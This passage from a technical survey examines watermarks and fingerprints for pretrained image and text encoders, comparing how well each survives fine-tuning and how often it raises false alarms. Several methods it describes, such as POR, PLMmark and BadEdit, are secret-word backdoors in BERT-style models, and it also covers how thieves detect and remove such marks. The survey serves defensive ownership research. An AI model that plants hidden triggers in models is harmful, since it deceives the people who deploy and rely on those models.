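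Lv and colleagues also compared their mark with SSLGuard by applying the entropy test to classifiers built on encoders with either mark:

| New task | Index, SSLGuard | Index, SSL-WM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.7 | 89.0 |
| CINIC-10 | −0.7 | 47.1 |
| GTSRB | 0.3 | 68.0 |
| STL-10 | 3.5 | 50.2 |

SSLGuard passed the threshold on only one of four tasks. It was not designed for this test, since the owner normally reads the mark from the features.

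The low scores are still surprising, because Jiang and colleagues later found that the features of patterned images had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 in SSLGuard encoders, the same as in SSL-WM encoders. Any head should give nearly the same answer for features that similar. The two teams may have used different patterns. In their comparison, Lv and colleagues used a pattern that covered 1.56 percent of the image (16 pixels in a 32 × 32 picture), and SSLGuard may need a larger one.

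### How sure is an index above three?

Lv and colleagues state that a model with an index above 3 has at least a 99.7 percent probability of carrying the mark. The figure comes from the normal distribution, in which 99.7 percent of values lie within three standard deviations of the mean. Applying it here has several problems.

The spread in the denominator comes only from clean sets, so it measures how much the entropy varies with the owner's choice of clean images. Putting a pattern on the images can shift the entropy even in an unmarked model, because the pattern hides part of each picture and looks unlike anything in the training data. Only tests on unmarked models can measure the size of that shift.

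The scores that Lv and colleagues report for 22 unmarked models do not fit the standard normal distribution. Two of the models scored −3.92 and −3.59. If the distribution were correct, two or more of 22 scores would fall beyond ±3 in only about one in 600 such experiments. A negative score cannot lead to a false accusation, because it means that the patterned images received more varied answers than the clean ones. But it is evidence that a pattern alone can move the index by more than three supposed standard deviations.

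Moreover, the 99.7 percent is how often an unmarked model would stay within the limits, not the probability that a high-scoring model is stolen. Suppose an owner tests 1,000 services, five of which use the stolen encoder. Even if only 0.135 percent of unmarked models scored above 3, as the normal distribution predicts, the owner would expect one or two false alarms in addition to the five real cases. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the owner would expect about 50.

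The data from Lv and colleagues cannot rule out such a rate. They found no false alarms among 22 independent models, but the true rate could still be as high as 13 percent at 95 percent confidence, and the 22 models came from only six encoders.

Jiang and colleagues, who propose a rival mark, later repeated the test. In classifiers built on SSL-WM encoders, more than 85 percent of the patterned images fell into one class, and the index ranged from 17.6 to 31.4. This independently confirms that the mark remains detectable in classifiers with new heads. In classifiers built on unmarked encoders, the largest class received only 10 to 15 percent of the patterned images. Yet their index ranged from 1.72 to 4.53, so at least one unmarked model exceeded the threshold of 3 and triggered a false alarm. Jiang and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that a thief could notice the mark, but don't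 comment on the false alarm.

An innocent model can score this high by putting slightly more of the patterned images into one class. Suppose a classifier with ten classes puts 15 percent of them into one class and spreads the rest evenly. The entropy is then 3.304 bits, only 0.018 below the maximum. If the classifier is right for 85 percent of clean images and its errors fall evenly on the other classes, clean sets of 300 images have a median entropy of about 3.316 bits, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.003 bits from chance variation between sets. The index is then about 4, which is enough to pass, although a marked model behaves very differently.

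Raising the threshold to 5 would clear all the unmarked models in both studies, but it would also miss three of the 22 marked models that Lv and colleagues tested. Also requiring that most patterned images share one label would probably separate marked and unmarked models better. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, the gap between 15 and 85 percent is large, and it doesn't depend on the MAD.

An owner could also measure the false-alarm rate on the suspect by trying other random patterns. If the owner drew the secret pattern at random and the suspect has no connection with it, it has a 1 in 100 chance of producing the most uniform answers of 100 patterns. This holds for any distribution of scores, however strongly the suspect favours one class. For a suspect with ten classes and 300 images per pattern, the test would take 30,000 queries. Wu and colleagues ran a similar, smaller test on their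 marked encoders by putting wrong patterns on images, and found that between 2 and 42 percent of the answers changed.

### Forging and detecting uniform answers

Adversarial patterns threaten both SSL-WM and the mark of Wu and colleagues. For an encoder with no watermark, Zhang and colleagues computed a perturbation that pulled the features of varied images towards those of one airplane. Someone who holds an encoder can therefore look for a pattern that makes its outputs uniform and falsely claim to have planted it as a watermark.

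Lv and colleagues propose to prevent this with a cryptographic hash function, as NeuralMark does for weight marks. The owner calculates the pattern as

p = Hash(info, key),

where info identifies the owner, for example by name, and key is a secret number. A forger who starts from a name and key gets a random pattern, to which the encoder has no special response, and nobody can work backwards from an effective pattern to a name and key. The hash matters as much as the uniform answers do, since without it the answers would prove only that somebody had found a suitable pattern. Lv and colleagues note that the mark of Wu and colleagues could use the same protection.

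A thief may also look for the mark to remove it. Lv and colleagues tried several detection methods on their encoders, and none reconstructed the pattern. Two of these methods, Neural Cleanse and ABS, search a classifier for a pattern that triggers a particular label. The patterns they found looked little or nothing like the real one.

Jiang and colleagues chose detectors better suited to this mark. DECREE searches an encoder for a small pattern that makes the features of many different images alike, which is what the SSL-WM loss creates. It flagged all 64 marked encoders and only one of 64 unmarked ones, and the patterns it reconstructed closely resembled the originals. MM-BD checks whether a classifier has one class whose score can exceed all others by an abnormal amount. On each of four tasks, it flagged all 64 classifiers built on marked encoders and none of the 64 built on unmarked ones.

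A thief who has reconstructed the pattern could refuse to answer images that carry it or try to train the response away. The claim that SSL-WM is hard to find therefore holds only for the detectors in the original study. This weakness comes from the design, because the encoder gives all patterned images the same features. Those shared features make any later head respond uniformly, but a detector can also look for them.

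### Spreading the patterned images out

Jiang and colleagues designed ArmSSL to keep the signal while removing the cluster. Their mark compares each image with its own patterned copy. During embedding, the owner picks one group of similar images from the training data and trains the encoder so that

|sim(g(x), g(x ⊕ p))|

is close to zero for every image x in the group, which puts the two sets of features at right angles. This resembles the first term in the loss of Wu and colleagues. Further loss terms pull the patterned copies towards the centres of several other groups of ordinary images and make their overall distribution match that of clean images. The patterned copies no longer form a cluster of their own. A last term keeps the features of clean images close to those of the original encoder.

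To check a suspect model, the owner sends it about 200 of these pairs and compares the confidence scores. A paired t-test then determines whether confidence falls by more than a set margin of 0.15 or 0.2 when the pattern is present. The images come from the owner's training data, so the owner doesn't need to collect any for the suspect model's task. Even if the model gives an image and its patterned copy the same label, its confidence in that label can still shift. However, the service has to return confidence scores, whereas SSL-WM works with labels alone.

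The detectors missed most of the marked models. MM-BD flagged at most four of 64 marked classifiers on any task, and DECREE flagged eight of 64 marked encoders.

The mark also survived full fine-tuning. For an ImageNet encoder fine-tuned on GTSRB to 93.5 percent accuracy, the t-test gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁴. For DINOv2, a recent self-supervised method that uses a transformer network, the p-value was about 10⁻¹⁷. Jiang and colleagues call their learning rate of 0.001 high, but they used stochastic gradient descent, for which this is the same low rate at which the abstract pictures of Adi and colleagues survived. They trained until the models stopped improving, and the accuracies are good, so the results apply to an ordinary thief but perhaps not to one who deliberately retrains more aggressively.

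The tiny p-values measure how unlikely it is that the confidence shift came from the choice of images, and they shrink as the owner sends more images. In a test with one encoder and its own original dataset, 20 pairs gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁷ and 500 pairs gave about 10⁻¹³⁹, although the mark was the same. A p-value of 10⁻⁴⁴ therefore shows that this model reacts to the pattern, but not how likely an independently trained model is to react the same way.

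Jiang and colleagues tested for false alarms on 64 unmarked encoders with the same architecture as the marked one. They varied the training data, the training settings, both or neither, and moved the encoders to the new tasks. None triggered a false alarm, and their average p-values were between 0.98 and 1. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 4.6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. This is a better control than earlier encoder marks had, because the unmarked encoders went through the same change of task as the stolen ones.

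ArmSSL fails against a thief who knows the pattern, the images and the embedding procedure, because the thief can train the encoder to undo the mark. When Jiang and colleagues did this, the mark disappeared from classifiers for traffic signs and house numbers, but accuracy fell by about 20 points.

### Tracing an encoder that carries no mark

Recent work suggests that an owner may be able to trace an encoder without changing it. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, present a method that identifies which of a set of candidate encoders a service uses, from the service's answers alone. They describe it as an attack on the service's privacy, and it worked on image encoders. An owner who suspects theft could use the result as evidence.

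*Fingerprinting Pre-trained Encoders under Arbitrary Downstream Fine-Tuning via Adversarial Shifting* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) developed this into a check for owners. The owner alters a group of different images until the encoder gives them almost the same features, which the paper calls a feature island. Any head built on that encoder should then put the whole group into one class. The owner sends several such groups to the suspect model and measures how well the labels within each group agree. SSL-WM uses the same signal, but it trains the encoder to respond to a pattern, whereas here the owner adjusts the images to fit the encoder. The method therefore works for encoders that are already in circulation and does not reduce their accuracy.

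When the thief trained only the last layer, more than 90 percent of the labels matched. Xu and colleagues report that the method also worked well when all layers were trained, and far better than the methods they compared it with. Its overall AUC was 0.96, meaning that a randomly chosen derived model scores higher than a randomly chosen independent one 96 percent of the time. Some independent models must have scored higher than some derived ones, because complete separation would give an AUC of 1, although Xu and colleagues describe the two groups as clearly separated.

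Lv and colleagues object to fingerprints of this kind because anyone with a copy of the encoder, including a thief, can run the same procedure and use a different group of images to support an equally strong claim of ownership.

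## Do marks in text encoders survive new language tasks?

Full fine-tuning was an additional test for most of the image encoders, but it is normal for text encoders. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) point out in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* that people who adapt the text encoder BERT usually retrain all its layers. The new tasks also differ more from one another. One thief may want to sort reviews into positive and negative, while another wants to find the names of drugs in medical reports or answer questions about a contract. SSL-WM passed its test on fully fine-tuned BERT classifiers, but many language tasks need a different kind of head.

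BERT splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts a special summary token in front. It then computes 768 features for every token. Let h₀ be the features of the summary token and h₁ to h_N those of the text's own tokens. Three common heads use them as follows:

- Text classification: the score of class c is v_c · h₀.
- Entity recognition, which tags each token as part of a drug name, a disease and so on: the score of tag c for token i is v_c · hᵢ.
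- Question answering, where the answer is a passage in a given text: the scores for starting and ending the answer at token i are s · hᵢ and e · hᵢ.

A mark that changes only h₀ can therefore work well in a classifier and be absent from the other two.

### Tying a secret word to a fixed vector

Shen and colleagues designed their method, POR (for "predefined output representation"), as an attack, but later work treats it as a watermark. They choose a secret word, such as "serendipity", and a fixed vector V, such as 768 ones. They then train a copy of BERT on texts that contain the word, minimising

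‖h₀ − V‖² + Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − h′ᵢ‖², for i from 1 to N,

where h′ᵢ are the features that the original BERT computes. On texts without the word, the training keeps all features, including h₀, close to the original ones.

As with SSL-WM's image pattern, a classifier built on this encoder should give every text with the secret word the same label, but the owner cannot choose which label. Shen and colleagues therefore use several words, each with a different vector. A classifier that assigns V to one of two classes will often assign −V to the other. With eight words, each with its own pattern of plus and minus ones, the words together produced on average 95 percent of the labels in a task with four news topics and 68 percent in a task with nine classes.

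The amount of new training data affected the mark more than the number of training epochs. On product reviews, most secret words kept their effect when the fine-tuning set was small, but they began to weaken at about 128,000 reviews and had no effect at 512,000. With a fixed set of reviews, the effect weakened during the early epochs and then mostly levelled off for the rest of the 25 epochs.

Words that matter for the new task also worked poorly as marks. An owner had to insert "bad" nearly 15 times on average to change a review's label, but needed to insert "the" fewer than two times. "The" occurred about 40,000 times in the training reviews, so frequent use alone does not erase a mark. Sentiment training probably changes how the encoder processes "bad" much more than how it processes "the".

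### PLMmark derives the words from a signature

Anyone can claim to have chosen "serendipity". In 2023, Li, Cheng and colleagues, in *PLMmark*, linked the secret words to the owner's identity. The owner writes an identity message and signs it with a private key, which produces a digital signature that anyone can check with the matching public key. A hash function then turns the signature into a chain of numbers:

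h₁ = Hash(signature), h₂ = Hash(h₁), and so on up to h₆.

(Here h is a hash value, not a feature.) Dividing each number by the size of BERT's vocabulary leaves a remainder, which gives the position in the vocabulary of the token that becomes a secret word.

PLMmark uses a contrastive loss instead of prescribing a vector for each secret word. The loss draws texts with the same secret word together and pushes them away from ordinary texts and from texts with other secret words. A second loss keeps the features of ordinary texts near those of the original model. The secret word on its own also lands in the same cluster as the texts that contain it, although the training doesn't directly optimize for this. The owner can therefore send a suspect classifier the single word to find out which label it gives the cluster.

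To verify an ownership claim, a trusted authority first checks the signature against the owner's public key and identity message. It then computes the six words and has the suspect classifier label each one alone. Next, it inserts each word five times into texts whose correct label differs from the word's label. The detection score is the share of these texts that switch to the word's label. This black-box check requires only the classifier's top label.

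Li and colleagues marked BERT, added new heads and fine-tuned the models for five tasks. They also tested POR with the same secret words:

| New task | Accuracy, unmarked | Accuracy, PLMmark | Detection, POR | Detection, PLMmark | Same test, unmarked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 92.3% | 91.2% | 77.6% | 99.6% | 10.2% |
| Film reviews, 5 classes | 53.0% | 52.4% | 84.4% | 99.9% | 17.4% |
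| Offensive posts | 84.8% | 84.4% | 96.9% | 99.9% | 40.4% |
| Spam e-mails | 99.7% | 99.0% | 46.9% | 98.8% | 1.0% |
| News topics | 94.3% | 94.0% | 32.9% | 91.8% | 4.7% |

Five insertions changed nearly all the labels on the spam e-mails, even though the e-mails average 695 words. The result was weakest on news topics, which had the largest training set, with 108,000 texts. This fits the finding that more new data weakens such marks. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, PLMmark's score was at least 86 percent on the reviews and offensive posts, but about 70 percent on spam and 68 percent on news.

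One decision threshold cannot serve every task, because inserting five arbitrary words into a short post can change whether even an unmarked model classifies it as offensive. Li and colleagues set each task's threshold 50 points above the unmarked model's score, which gives about 90 percent for offensive posts and 51 percent for spam. All the PLMmark results for BERT pass, while POR fails on spam and news.

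The signature makes forgery harder, but a forger could still exploit the freedom to word the identity message. Li and colleagues argue that a forger cannot work backwards from effective words to a signature. The forger could instead write many slightly different messages, sign each one and keep the best set of words. In review classification, a word like "awful" gets a negative label on its own and may turn a short positive review negative, as a mark would. If one vocabulary entry in 20 had this effect, the forger would need about 20⁶, or 64 million, attempts to get six of them. At 1,000 signatures per second, that would take less than a day. The authority could prevent this by prescribing the exact wording of the message.

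A thief can also search for the cluster that makes this kind of mark detectable. In *Patronus*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that different texts containing the same secret word had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 in a BERT model with such a backdoor, compared with 0.65 in an unmarked one. Their search method uses this difference to reconstruct the secret words, with a reported detection recall of at least 98.3 percent. Further training then reduced the words' effect to the level of unmarked models.

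### Why the type of head matters

Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Copyright of Medical Pre-trained Language Models*, tested POR and PLMmark with BioBERT, a BERT model for medical texts, on entity recognition, question answering and relation extraction, three common tasks for medical text encoders. Both marks did fairly well on relation extraction, a form of text classification used, for example, to determine whether a text links a gene to a disease. PLMmark scored 67 and 77 percent on two datasets, and POR scored 89 and 93 percent when the test inserted four secret words. On four entity-recognition datasets, PLMmark scored at most 29 percent and POR at most 17.

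POR fails on entity recognition because its training loss moves only h₀ to the fixed vector and keeps h₁ to h_N at their normal values. An entity-recognition head uses only h₁ to h_N, so its inputs don't carry the mark.

Shen and colleagues had already solved this problem by choosing different features. They tied the features of every token to the fixed vector, then fine-tuned the model for entity recognition. Inserting either of two secret words reduced its accuracy on named entities from 98.5 percent to almost zero, mostly because the model tagged the entities as ordinary words. So a fixed vector can mark an entity recogniser if the owner has marked the features its head uses. An owner who does not know the future task could assign one secret word to h₀ and another to all the tokens. Shen and colleagues tested a similar combination, in which one word acted on h₀ and the other on the average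 of all tokens, and both words survived.

Question answering is harder for this design. If all tokens have the same features, they all get the same score as the start of the answer, so the scores don't single out any passage. The owner would have to look for a breakdown instead of a consistent answer. In tests by Kong and colleagues, PLMmark scored 55 and 71 percent on two question sets, well above the unmarked model's 18 and 20 percent. POR with four inserted words scored 43 and 50 percent, but the unmarked model scored higher on the same test, at 71 and 57 percent. The inserted words disturbed the answers even without a mark, so POR's scores were not evidence of one.

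### Extra layers that erase the text

Masrani, Akbari and colleagues (2024), in *Task-Agnostic Language Model Watermarking via High Entropy Passthrough Layers*, avoid the need for a consistent label. Their method, PTLayer, inserts additional layers into a finished model. For ordinary text, training makes each new layer pass its input on almost unchanged. If the text contains a secret key, a string of random characters, training pushes the final features towards

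(1/768, 1/768, …, 1/768).

These numbers are so small that the features contribute almost nothing to a head's scores. The scores then depend mostly on the head's constants, and if these are small too, all classes get similar probabilities. The same should happen to tags in entity recognition and to positions in question answering, so the design does not depend on one type of task. The owner sends texts with and without the key and counts how often the key raises the entropy of the answer by more than a set amount. With two classes, going from 99 percent confidence to an even split raises the entropy from 0.08 bits to 1 bit.

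Masrani and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of marked BERT models on seven classification datasets. With three extra layers placed before layers 3, 5 and 8, the average detection score was 97.0 percent and the false-positive rate was 5.3 percent. However, this arrangement had a false-positive rate of 25 percent on one dataset, where the task is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Placing the extra layers before layers 1, 3 and 5 gave an average detection score of 95.9 percent and a false-positive rate of 2.1 percent. Neither arrangement noticeably reduced task accuracy compared with the other marks tested. The check requires class probabilities, so it fails on a classifier that returns only a label.

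A thief can count the layers and delete the extra ones. Masrani and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a text-generating model, and then trained it further. With one extra layer, the right key still raised the entropy in 88 percent of tests, but wrong keys did so in 86 percent, so the check could no longer reliably distinguish them. With three or five extra layers, the mark remained detectable and wrong keys almost never worked, but deleting the layers damaged the model more. Its accuracy in predicting the last word of a passage fell from 25 to 18 percent with three layers and from 24 to 7 percent with five.

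### VertMark makes one word stand for another

*VertMark* (Cheng, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives a rare word the meaning of a common one instead of adding an unusual response. It extends a method that Kong and colleagues developed earlier for medical models, in which "crater" stands for "gene" and "dragons" for "cancer". A marked model processes a report about "dragons" as if it were about cancer, regardless of how the head uses the result.

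A language model begins by looking up each token in a table that holds one vector, called an embedding, per token. VertMark overwrites the embeddings of eight rare words t with slightly altered copies of the embeddings of eight common medical, financial or legal terms r:

E(t) = E(r) / 1.5 + noise.

As in PLMmark, a signature and a hash function select the rare words, but from a list of words that each make up 0.001 to 0.01 percent of the text in the field. The owner picks the common terms by hand. Marking takes about ten seconds and involves no training.

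The mark lasts because fine-tuning changes the embedding table little. In an encoder with a task head, a word's embedding gets a gradient only when the word occurs in the training text, and the thief's texts seldom contain the rare words. The layers above the table may change a lot, but they process both words in the same way. By contrast, when Shen and colleagues swapped embedding tables between a BERT marked with POR and an unmarked one, the response stayed with the marked encoder's upper layers.

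The noise hides the copies. It averages 0.1, which moves each rare word's embedding about 2.8 units (0.1 × √768) away from the term it imitates, so comparing distances does not reveal the pairs. BERT still works despite this large shift because its next step subtracts the average of the 768 numbers, which cancels anything added equally to all of them. The random part of the noise has to stay small. When Cheng and colleagues raised its setting from 0.01 to 0.1, detection in the medical relation task fell from 91 percent to zero.

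This disguise may not hide the mark from a thief who knows the method. Averaging the numbers in each word's embedding would probably reveal eight words whose averages are about 0.1 too high, and the thief could then overwrite those eight embeddings with almost no damage to the model. Cheng and colleagues tested attacks that alter or reset the whole embedding table, because they consider the individual words too hard to find.

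To check a suspect model, the owner writes ten texts for each of the eight terms and sends three versions of each text. One contains the common term, one the secret word and one a control word that plays no part in the mark. Let a be the number of texts for which the secret word and the common term get different answers, and b the number for which the secret word and the control word do. The detection score is

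(b − a) / b.

If a is 4 and b is 60, the score is 93 percent. The control word is necessary because many models, marked or not, give the same answer when a single word changes. Owners should report both counts along with the score, because the score doesn't show how many answers changed. If a is 1 and b is only 5, the score is still 80 percent, but the evidence is much weaker.

### How the five marks compare

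Cheng and colleagues marked BioBERT, FinBERT (finance) and LexLM (law) with each of five methods and fine-tuned them for seven tasks. The fifth method, BadEdit, edits a model's weights directly so that a secret word leads to a chosen output. The marks had these effects on task performance, measured by each task's usual score:

| New task | Unmarked | POR | PLMmark | BadEdit | PTLayer | VertMark |
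|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical entity recognition | 93.6 | 93.6 | 93.0 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 93.6 |
| Medical relation extraction | 85.5 | 84.1 | 82.9 | 84.7 | 82.5 | 85.5 |
| Medical question answering | 40.3 | 37.7 | 32.5 | 40.2 | 38.7 | 40.3 |
| Financial sentiment | 83.3 | 82.7 | 81.3 | 81.6 | 80.3 | 83.1 |
| Financial news titles | 92.7 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 92.6 | 92.5 | 92.7 |
| Legal document labels | 71.3 | 65.1 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 64.2 | 71.3 |
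| Legal multiple choice | 76.0 | 41.2 | 75.1 | 71.1 | 75.6 | 76.0 |

The next table gives the detection scores in percent, with the false-positive rate on the unmarked model in brackets:

| New task | POR | PLMmark | BadEdit | PTLayer | VertMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical entity recognition | 1.6 (2.0) | 4.3 (4.3) | 8.7 (9.4) | 64.4 (4.8) | 94.1 (14.1) |
| Medical relation extraction | 48.8 (1.4) | 58.2 (11.6) | 42.6 (28.8) | 68.0 (10.7) | 90.6 (0.0) |
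| Medical question answering | 17.1 (10.0) | 41.4 (17.1) | 28.6 (27.1) | 90.0 (44.3) | 87.1 (15.7) |
| Financial sentiment | 56.5 (1.9) | 78.2 (5.4) | 2.0 (2.3) | 61.9 (10.6) | 93.5 (0.0) |
| Financial news titles | 91.6 (19.1) | 89.5 (28.3) | 6.1 (6.2) | 100.0 (17.1) | 86.1 (0.0) |
| Legal document labels | 68.7 (14.4) | 21.4 (21.4) | 18.6 (15.1) | 66.8 (22.6) | 87.0 (18.3) |
| Legal multiple choice | 15.6 (2.6) | 4.4 (1.0) | 1.9 (2.1) | 25.3 (10.8) | 80.5 (0.0) |

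POR and PLMmark score about 90 percent on news titles, an ordinary classification task, but no better than an unmarked model on entity recognition. Their failure on multiple choice probably also comes from the head, which usually scores each option separately with the same weights and picks the highest score. If a secret word in the question gives every option the same features, all the scores are equal and the word doesn't produce a consistent answer. The type of head doesn't explain everything, because PLMmark also had no detectable mark in legal document labelling, where POR did.

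On most of these tasks, a model marked with BadEdit is barely distinguishable from an unmarked one. BadEdit ties its secret word to an output of the original model, and the new head lacks that output. On six text-generation tasks, where models keep their vocabulary of outputs, BadEdit scored between 59 and 85 percent.

VertMark is the only method that scores above 80 percent on all seven tasks, and it barely reduces task performance. PTLayer also leaves a signal in all seven, but a weak one in multiple choice. It scores 90 percent on question answering, but the unmarked model already scores 44 percent there. The comparison somewhat favours VertMark, because POR and PLMmark did not include tests for entity recognition or question answering, so others had to devise them.

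For each task, the false-positive rate comes from only one model, the owner's own before it was marked. The rates therefore do not show how a competitor's medical encoder would respond, although such an encoder is unlikely to treat "dragons" as "cancer". In a reassuring test on marked legal classifiers, the right owner's secret words scored at least 85 percent and other owners' words at most 19 percent.

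In *SAME*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) extend the idea of substitute words to the entire vocabulary. Every token gets a second, secret embedding, and the model is trained to respond the same way to a text in either form. They marked Qwen3-8B, a general language model, and fine-tuned it on film reviews using only the normal embeddings. Afterwards, the model still gave a predefined response to secret inputs every time. It also classified 68 percent of secretly encoded reviews correctly, compared with 95 percent of normal ones and 50 percent expected from guessing. The owner can write new secret texts for whatever task the thief chooses, but has to feed embeddings directly into the suspect model, which isn't possible through a service that accepts only text.

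## Can a mark be checked when the new task is not classification?

A thief can also use a stolen encoder to build a model that isn't a classifier, such as a segmentation model, which assigns every pixel of a picture to a category, or a robot policy, which returns movements. Most of the checks described so far count how often a secret pattern or word changes a label or produces the same one, but these models don't return a single label to count.

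Triggers designed for classifiers work badly in segmentation. *StealthMark* (2026), which proposes a subtler mark for medical images, reports that they produce extreme and unstable maps, in which background pixels become foreground and vice versa. One network's Dice score, which measures how well its maps overlap the correct ones, was 90.9 with a classifier-style trigger and 94.7 without a mark.

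Robot policies are hard to tell apart by their outputs, because two policies that succeed at the same task move in much the same way. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar policies' responses to a set of test inputs were, with 1 meaning identical. A policy derived from the owner's scored 0.9989, and an unmarked one scored 0.9979. A trigger that forced an unusual movement would be easier to detect, but it could also make the robot dangerous.

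### A secret vector in the features

Whatever a thief's head returns, the encoder still produces features. An owner who can obtain them can hide a message in them and read it with a secret decoder. *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (2020) describes an early version from 2018, in which the average activations of chosen layers encode a string of bits. Cong, He and Zhang (2022), in *SSLGuard*, designed the first such mark for encoders pre-trained without labels. The owner's key has three parts:

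- a secret vector s of 256 random numbers,
- a verification set of 100 ImageNet photographs, with a trigger pattern over 35 percent of each,
- a decoder G, a small network that turns the encoder's features into 256 numbers.

For each picture x in the verification set, the owner computes the cosine similarity between G(g(x)) and s, where g(x) are the suspect encoder's features. A picture counts as a match if the similarity is above 0.5, and the owner declares the mark present if more than half the pictures match. The cosine similarity of two random directions in 256 dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√256, or 0.0625, so 0.5 is eight standard deviations above the mean.

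This calculation assumes that the decoder turns an innocent encoder's features into random directions, but a trained decoder doesn't necessarily do that. Cong and colleagues found no matches in the unmarked version of each of their three encoders, but they had trained the decoder to give that result. In a better test, they applied each encoder's key to the other two marked encoders. None of the six wrong pairings produced a match, though six pairings are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate.

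Cong and colleagues were mainly concerned with thieves who never obtain the weights but collect the features a paid service returns and train a new encoder to reproduce them. They put the cost of copying one encoder this way at $72, compared with $5,714 for training the original. To guard against this, the owner also trains a second encoder during marking to imitate the marked one, and adjusts the trigger and decoder until they work on both. In copies produced by simulated attacks, between 90 and 100 percent of the pictures matched, but none did when the second encoder was left out of training.

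These experiments don't show whether the mark survives full fine-tuning for a new task. Cong and colleagues kept the encoder frozen when they trained new classifiers on it. In their fine-tuning test, they pruned the marked encoder by setting its smallest weights to zero, then trained it to reproduce its original features. That training restores the mark, whereas training for a new task would move the features away from the originals.

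The owner also has to see the features. Cong and colleagues call their check black-box because some services sell features directly, but Lv and colleagues found that it does not work behind a classifier that returns only labels. ArmSSL avoids this limit because the owner can use either the features or a classifier's answers. For a marked DINOv2 encoder, Jiang and colleagues obtained a p-value of about 10⁻³² from the features and 10⁻²⁵ from a classifier's answers.

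### ActiveMark sends a message through the model

Chistyakova and Pautov (2025), in *ACTIVEMARK*, tested a feature mark after full fine-tuning for both classification and segmentation. They marked CLIP and DINOv2, which consist of a series of transformer blocks. The owner leaves the early blocks unchanged and retrains the later ones together with two small networks, a writer and a decoder. (The paper calls the writer an encoder, a word reserved here for the model itself.)

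The owner picks 1,000 ImageNet photographs and gives each a random message m of 32 bits. For each photograph x, the method works as follows:

1. The early blocks compute an internal representation p(x), which has many channels.
2. The writer combines the first channel with the message and produces a replacement for that channel.
3. The later blocks process the altered representation and produce the final features.
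4. The decoder turns these features into 32 numbers and reads each as 1 if it is at least one half, and as 0 otherwise.

If m′ is the message that comes out, q(x) the original model's features and q̃(x) the marked model's, training minimises

‖q(x) − q̃(x)‖ + λ‖m − m′‖₁.

The first term keeps the model useful, and the second penalises wrong bits. Marking took 35 minutes on one graphics processor, and reading all 1,000 messages took four minutes.

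The method's name refers to an effect that *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al.) describes, in which a few activations can be up to 100,000 times larger than the others and stay nearly constant whatever the input. In the image encoders, very large activations begin at block 12 of CLIP and block 18 of DINOv2. Chistyakova and Pautov expected these blocks to be good places for the message because they strongly affect everything after them.

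Their tests on CLIP partly support this. When the message was inserted at block 11, about 11 of the 32 bits were wrong, compared with 0.14 at block 12. After fine-tuning for segmentation, 98.3 percent of the block-12 messages still had at most four wrong bits. But that share varied at later blocks, with 61 percent at block 14 and 94.5 percent at block 21, so large activations alone do not explain where a message survives.

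Verification needs access to the suspect model's internals. The verifier has to stop the computation halfway, overwrite a channel, run the remaining blocks and give the resulting features to the decoder. A service that returns only a map or a label does not allow this.

The procedure also changes what a match means. An unmarked model can match a trigger set's random labels only by luck. But in ActiveMark, the owner feeds the message into the suspect model during the test. The mark is the later blocks' ability to carry that message to the decoder in readable form, and an unmarked model might have some of that ability too.

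An unmarked copy of the same base model is the most likely to be mistaken for a marked one. Chistyakova and Pautov started from public versions of CLIP and DINOv2, which other companies can also use, and training kept the marked model's features close to the original's. Their DINOv2 results include two unmarked models, CLIP and a DINOv2 variant with extra internal tokens called registers, but not the original DINOv2. Running the decoder on the original DINOv2, before and after fine-tuning, would show whether the test detects the owner's mark or just the public model it was built on.

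### RandMark puts the message in the picture

In a second method, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *RandMark*, moved the message from an inner channel to the input. The owner trains the whole model this time. The writer network takes a trigger picture with random noise added, combines it with the message and passes the result to the model. The decoder then reads the message from the final features:

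m′ⱼ = d(f̃(e(x + εⱼ, m))), for j from 1 to K,

where e is the writer, f̃ the marked model, d the decoder and εⱼ the noise in the j-th of K versions of the picture. Training reduces the average error over all K versions while keeping the features of ordinary pictures close to the original. In verification, a picture counts as a match if the average number of wrong bits is at most five.

Averaging over noisy versions should favour messages that do not depend on fine details of the input. The design also makes verification easier, because the owner can submit prepared pictures without changing anything inside the model. However, the owner still needs the model's output features, so they cannot check a service that returns only the final task result. An unmarked model could also pass on some of the message, since the writer puts it into the input.

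### Detection after classification and segmentation

For both methods, Chistyakova and Pautov fine-tuned every layer of the marked models for ten epochs. The new tasks were to sort 18,175 product pictures into nine categories and to label the pixels of 7,118 food pictures with more than 100 kinds of food. They also tested ActiveMark on 37 breeds of cats and dogs. The table gives the share of the 1,000 trigger pictures that matched for DINOv2. The last two columns show ADV-TRA and IPGuard, fingerprinting methods that identify a classifier by its outputs on specially chosen inputs.

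| Model tested | ActiveMark | RandMark | ADV-TRA | IPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned for product categories | 99.8–100% | 87.0% | 12.3–70.3% | 0–20.0% |
| Fine-tuned for pet breeds | 84.2% | not tested | 2.1% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned for food segmentation | 99.0% | 75.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% of weights pruned | 100% | 100% | 100% | 53.0% |
| 40% of weights pruned | 49.5% | 100% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Unmarked DINOv2 with registers | 0% | 0% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
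| Unmarked CLIP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The ranges for product categories come from two learning-rate schedules. ActiveMark survived fine-tuning better than RandMark, especially for segmentation, while RandMark withstood heavy pruning better. Moving to segmentation is a larger change than any of the classifier transfers because it changes the form of the output as well as its categories. Even in the weaker result, three quarters of the messages remained readable.

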